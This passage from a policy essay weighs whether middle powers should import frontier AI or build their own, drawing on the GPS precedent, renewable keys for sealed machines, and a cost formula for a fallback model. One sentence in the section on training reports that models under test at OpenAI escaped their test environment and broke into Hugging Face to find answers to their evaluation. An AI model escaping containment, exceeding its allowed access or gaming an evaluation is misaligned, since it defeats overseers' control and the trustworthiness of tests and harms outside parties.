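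The precedent favours building your own system, but it is weaker for AI because models become outdated faster than navigation systems. A satellite that gives accurate positions in 2016 is still useful even if a rival system has done the same since the 1990s, whereas a model that arrives 14 years late, or even two, is no longer at the frontier. An additional GPS user also costs the United States nothing, while every question to a hosted model uses scarce chips, so the model's supplier can have ordinary commercial reasons to put foreign users last.

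GPS also shows how an owner can make its promises more believable. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal, so a later president couldn't simply turn that feature back on. The United States could still jam signals in a particular region. Owners of AI models could similarly give up some control by issuing longer-lasting keys to sealed machines.

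Suppose a key lasts 12 months and the owner replaces it once a year. If the owner decides to stop renewing it at a random moment, the ally has six months left on average, but it might have only a day. If the owner instead issues a new 12-month key every month, the ally always has at least 11 months. By the time the key expired, the ally could probably download an open model as good as the one it was losing, if open models keep improving at their recent pace. But the owner would be slower to stop misuse, because a machine that fell into the wrong hands might keep working for a year.

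### Whether middle powers should import or build

Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, advises middle powers to buy frontier AI rather than try to build it. Leicht thinks they are very unlikely to reach the frontier because they lack the money, energy, chips and talent, and American capacity is growing faster than even their most ambitious plans. A cheaper new method wouldn't close the gap, since finding one also takes computing power. In Leicht's view, the greatest danger is a national project that fails slowly. Ministers who have put a few hundred million into it will keep waiting for results, and may push their own companies and civil servants to use an inferior product.

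Leicht wants governments to negotiate national agreements with developers rather than rely on ordinary subscriptions, and suggests a different safeguard for each risk. Customers should keep their software easy to move to a competitor in case a supplier raises its prices. Importers should spread their contracts over data centres in several places in case a supplier diverts scarce computing power to its own country. Leicht also recommends preparing for a complete cutoff with secure domestic sites for the most sensitive work and a weaker model from a dependable ally as a fallback.

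Leicht calls a complete cutoff a "nuclear option" that would destroy the exporter's credibility for a long time. The events of June suggest that the damage may be smaller if the exporter has no close competitor. By July, European officials were again seeking access to one of the models that Washington had cut off. Axios reported that an EU delegation was in Washington to work out the terms of a technology dialogue that would include frontier models.

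Abecassis and colleagues think importers would have to choose between relying on foreign models, which the supplier can restrict, and holding back, which would leave their economies and armies behind. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add that no import contract can give a customer a say in how the developer trains the model. This matters because some of the worrying model behaviour in 2026 may have come from training. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for the answers to their evaluation. A government that only buys access can't decide how developers reward honesty or how fast they proceed.

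This is a good reason to want influence, but members of a joint project would control only their own model, and they would still share the internet with everyone else's models. They might also be tempted to cut corners on safety if they fell behind, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that a partnership would not be safer by default.

The two camps are closer on the value of a fallback. A simple formula gives a limit on what one is worth. Let q be the chance of a cutoff in a given year, C the harm it would do to a country, and r the share of that harm that the fallback would prevent. The fallback is worth buying if its yearly cost F satisfies:

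F < q × C × r

If q is 5 percent, C is $10 billion and r is one half, the country should pay up to $250 million a year, which is far too little for its own frontier project. Ten similar countries could together justify $2.5 billion a year. On the blueprint's projections, this would pay for a leading training run in 2026 but not in 2027, and it would not pay for the cluster in either year. The inputs are invented, and C would rise as governments relied on AI for more of their work. With numbers like these, though, the ten countries would do better to buy frontier access from American companies and jointly maintain a cheaper model that is several months behind the frontier.
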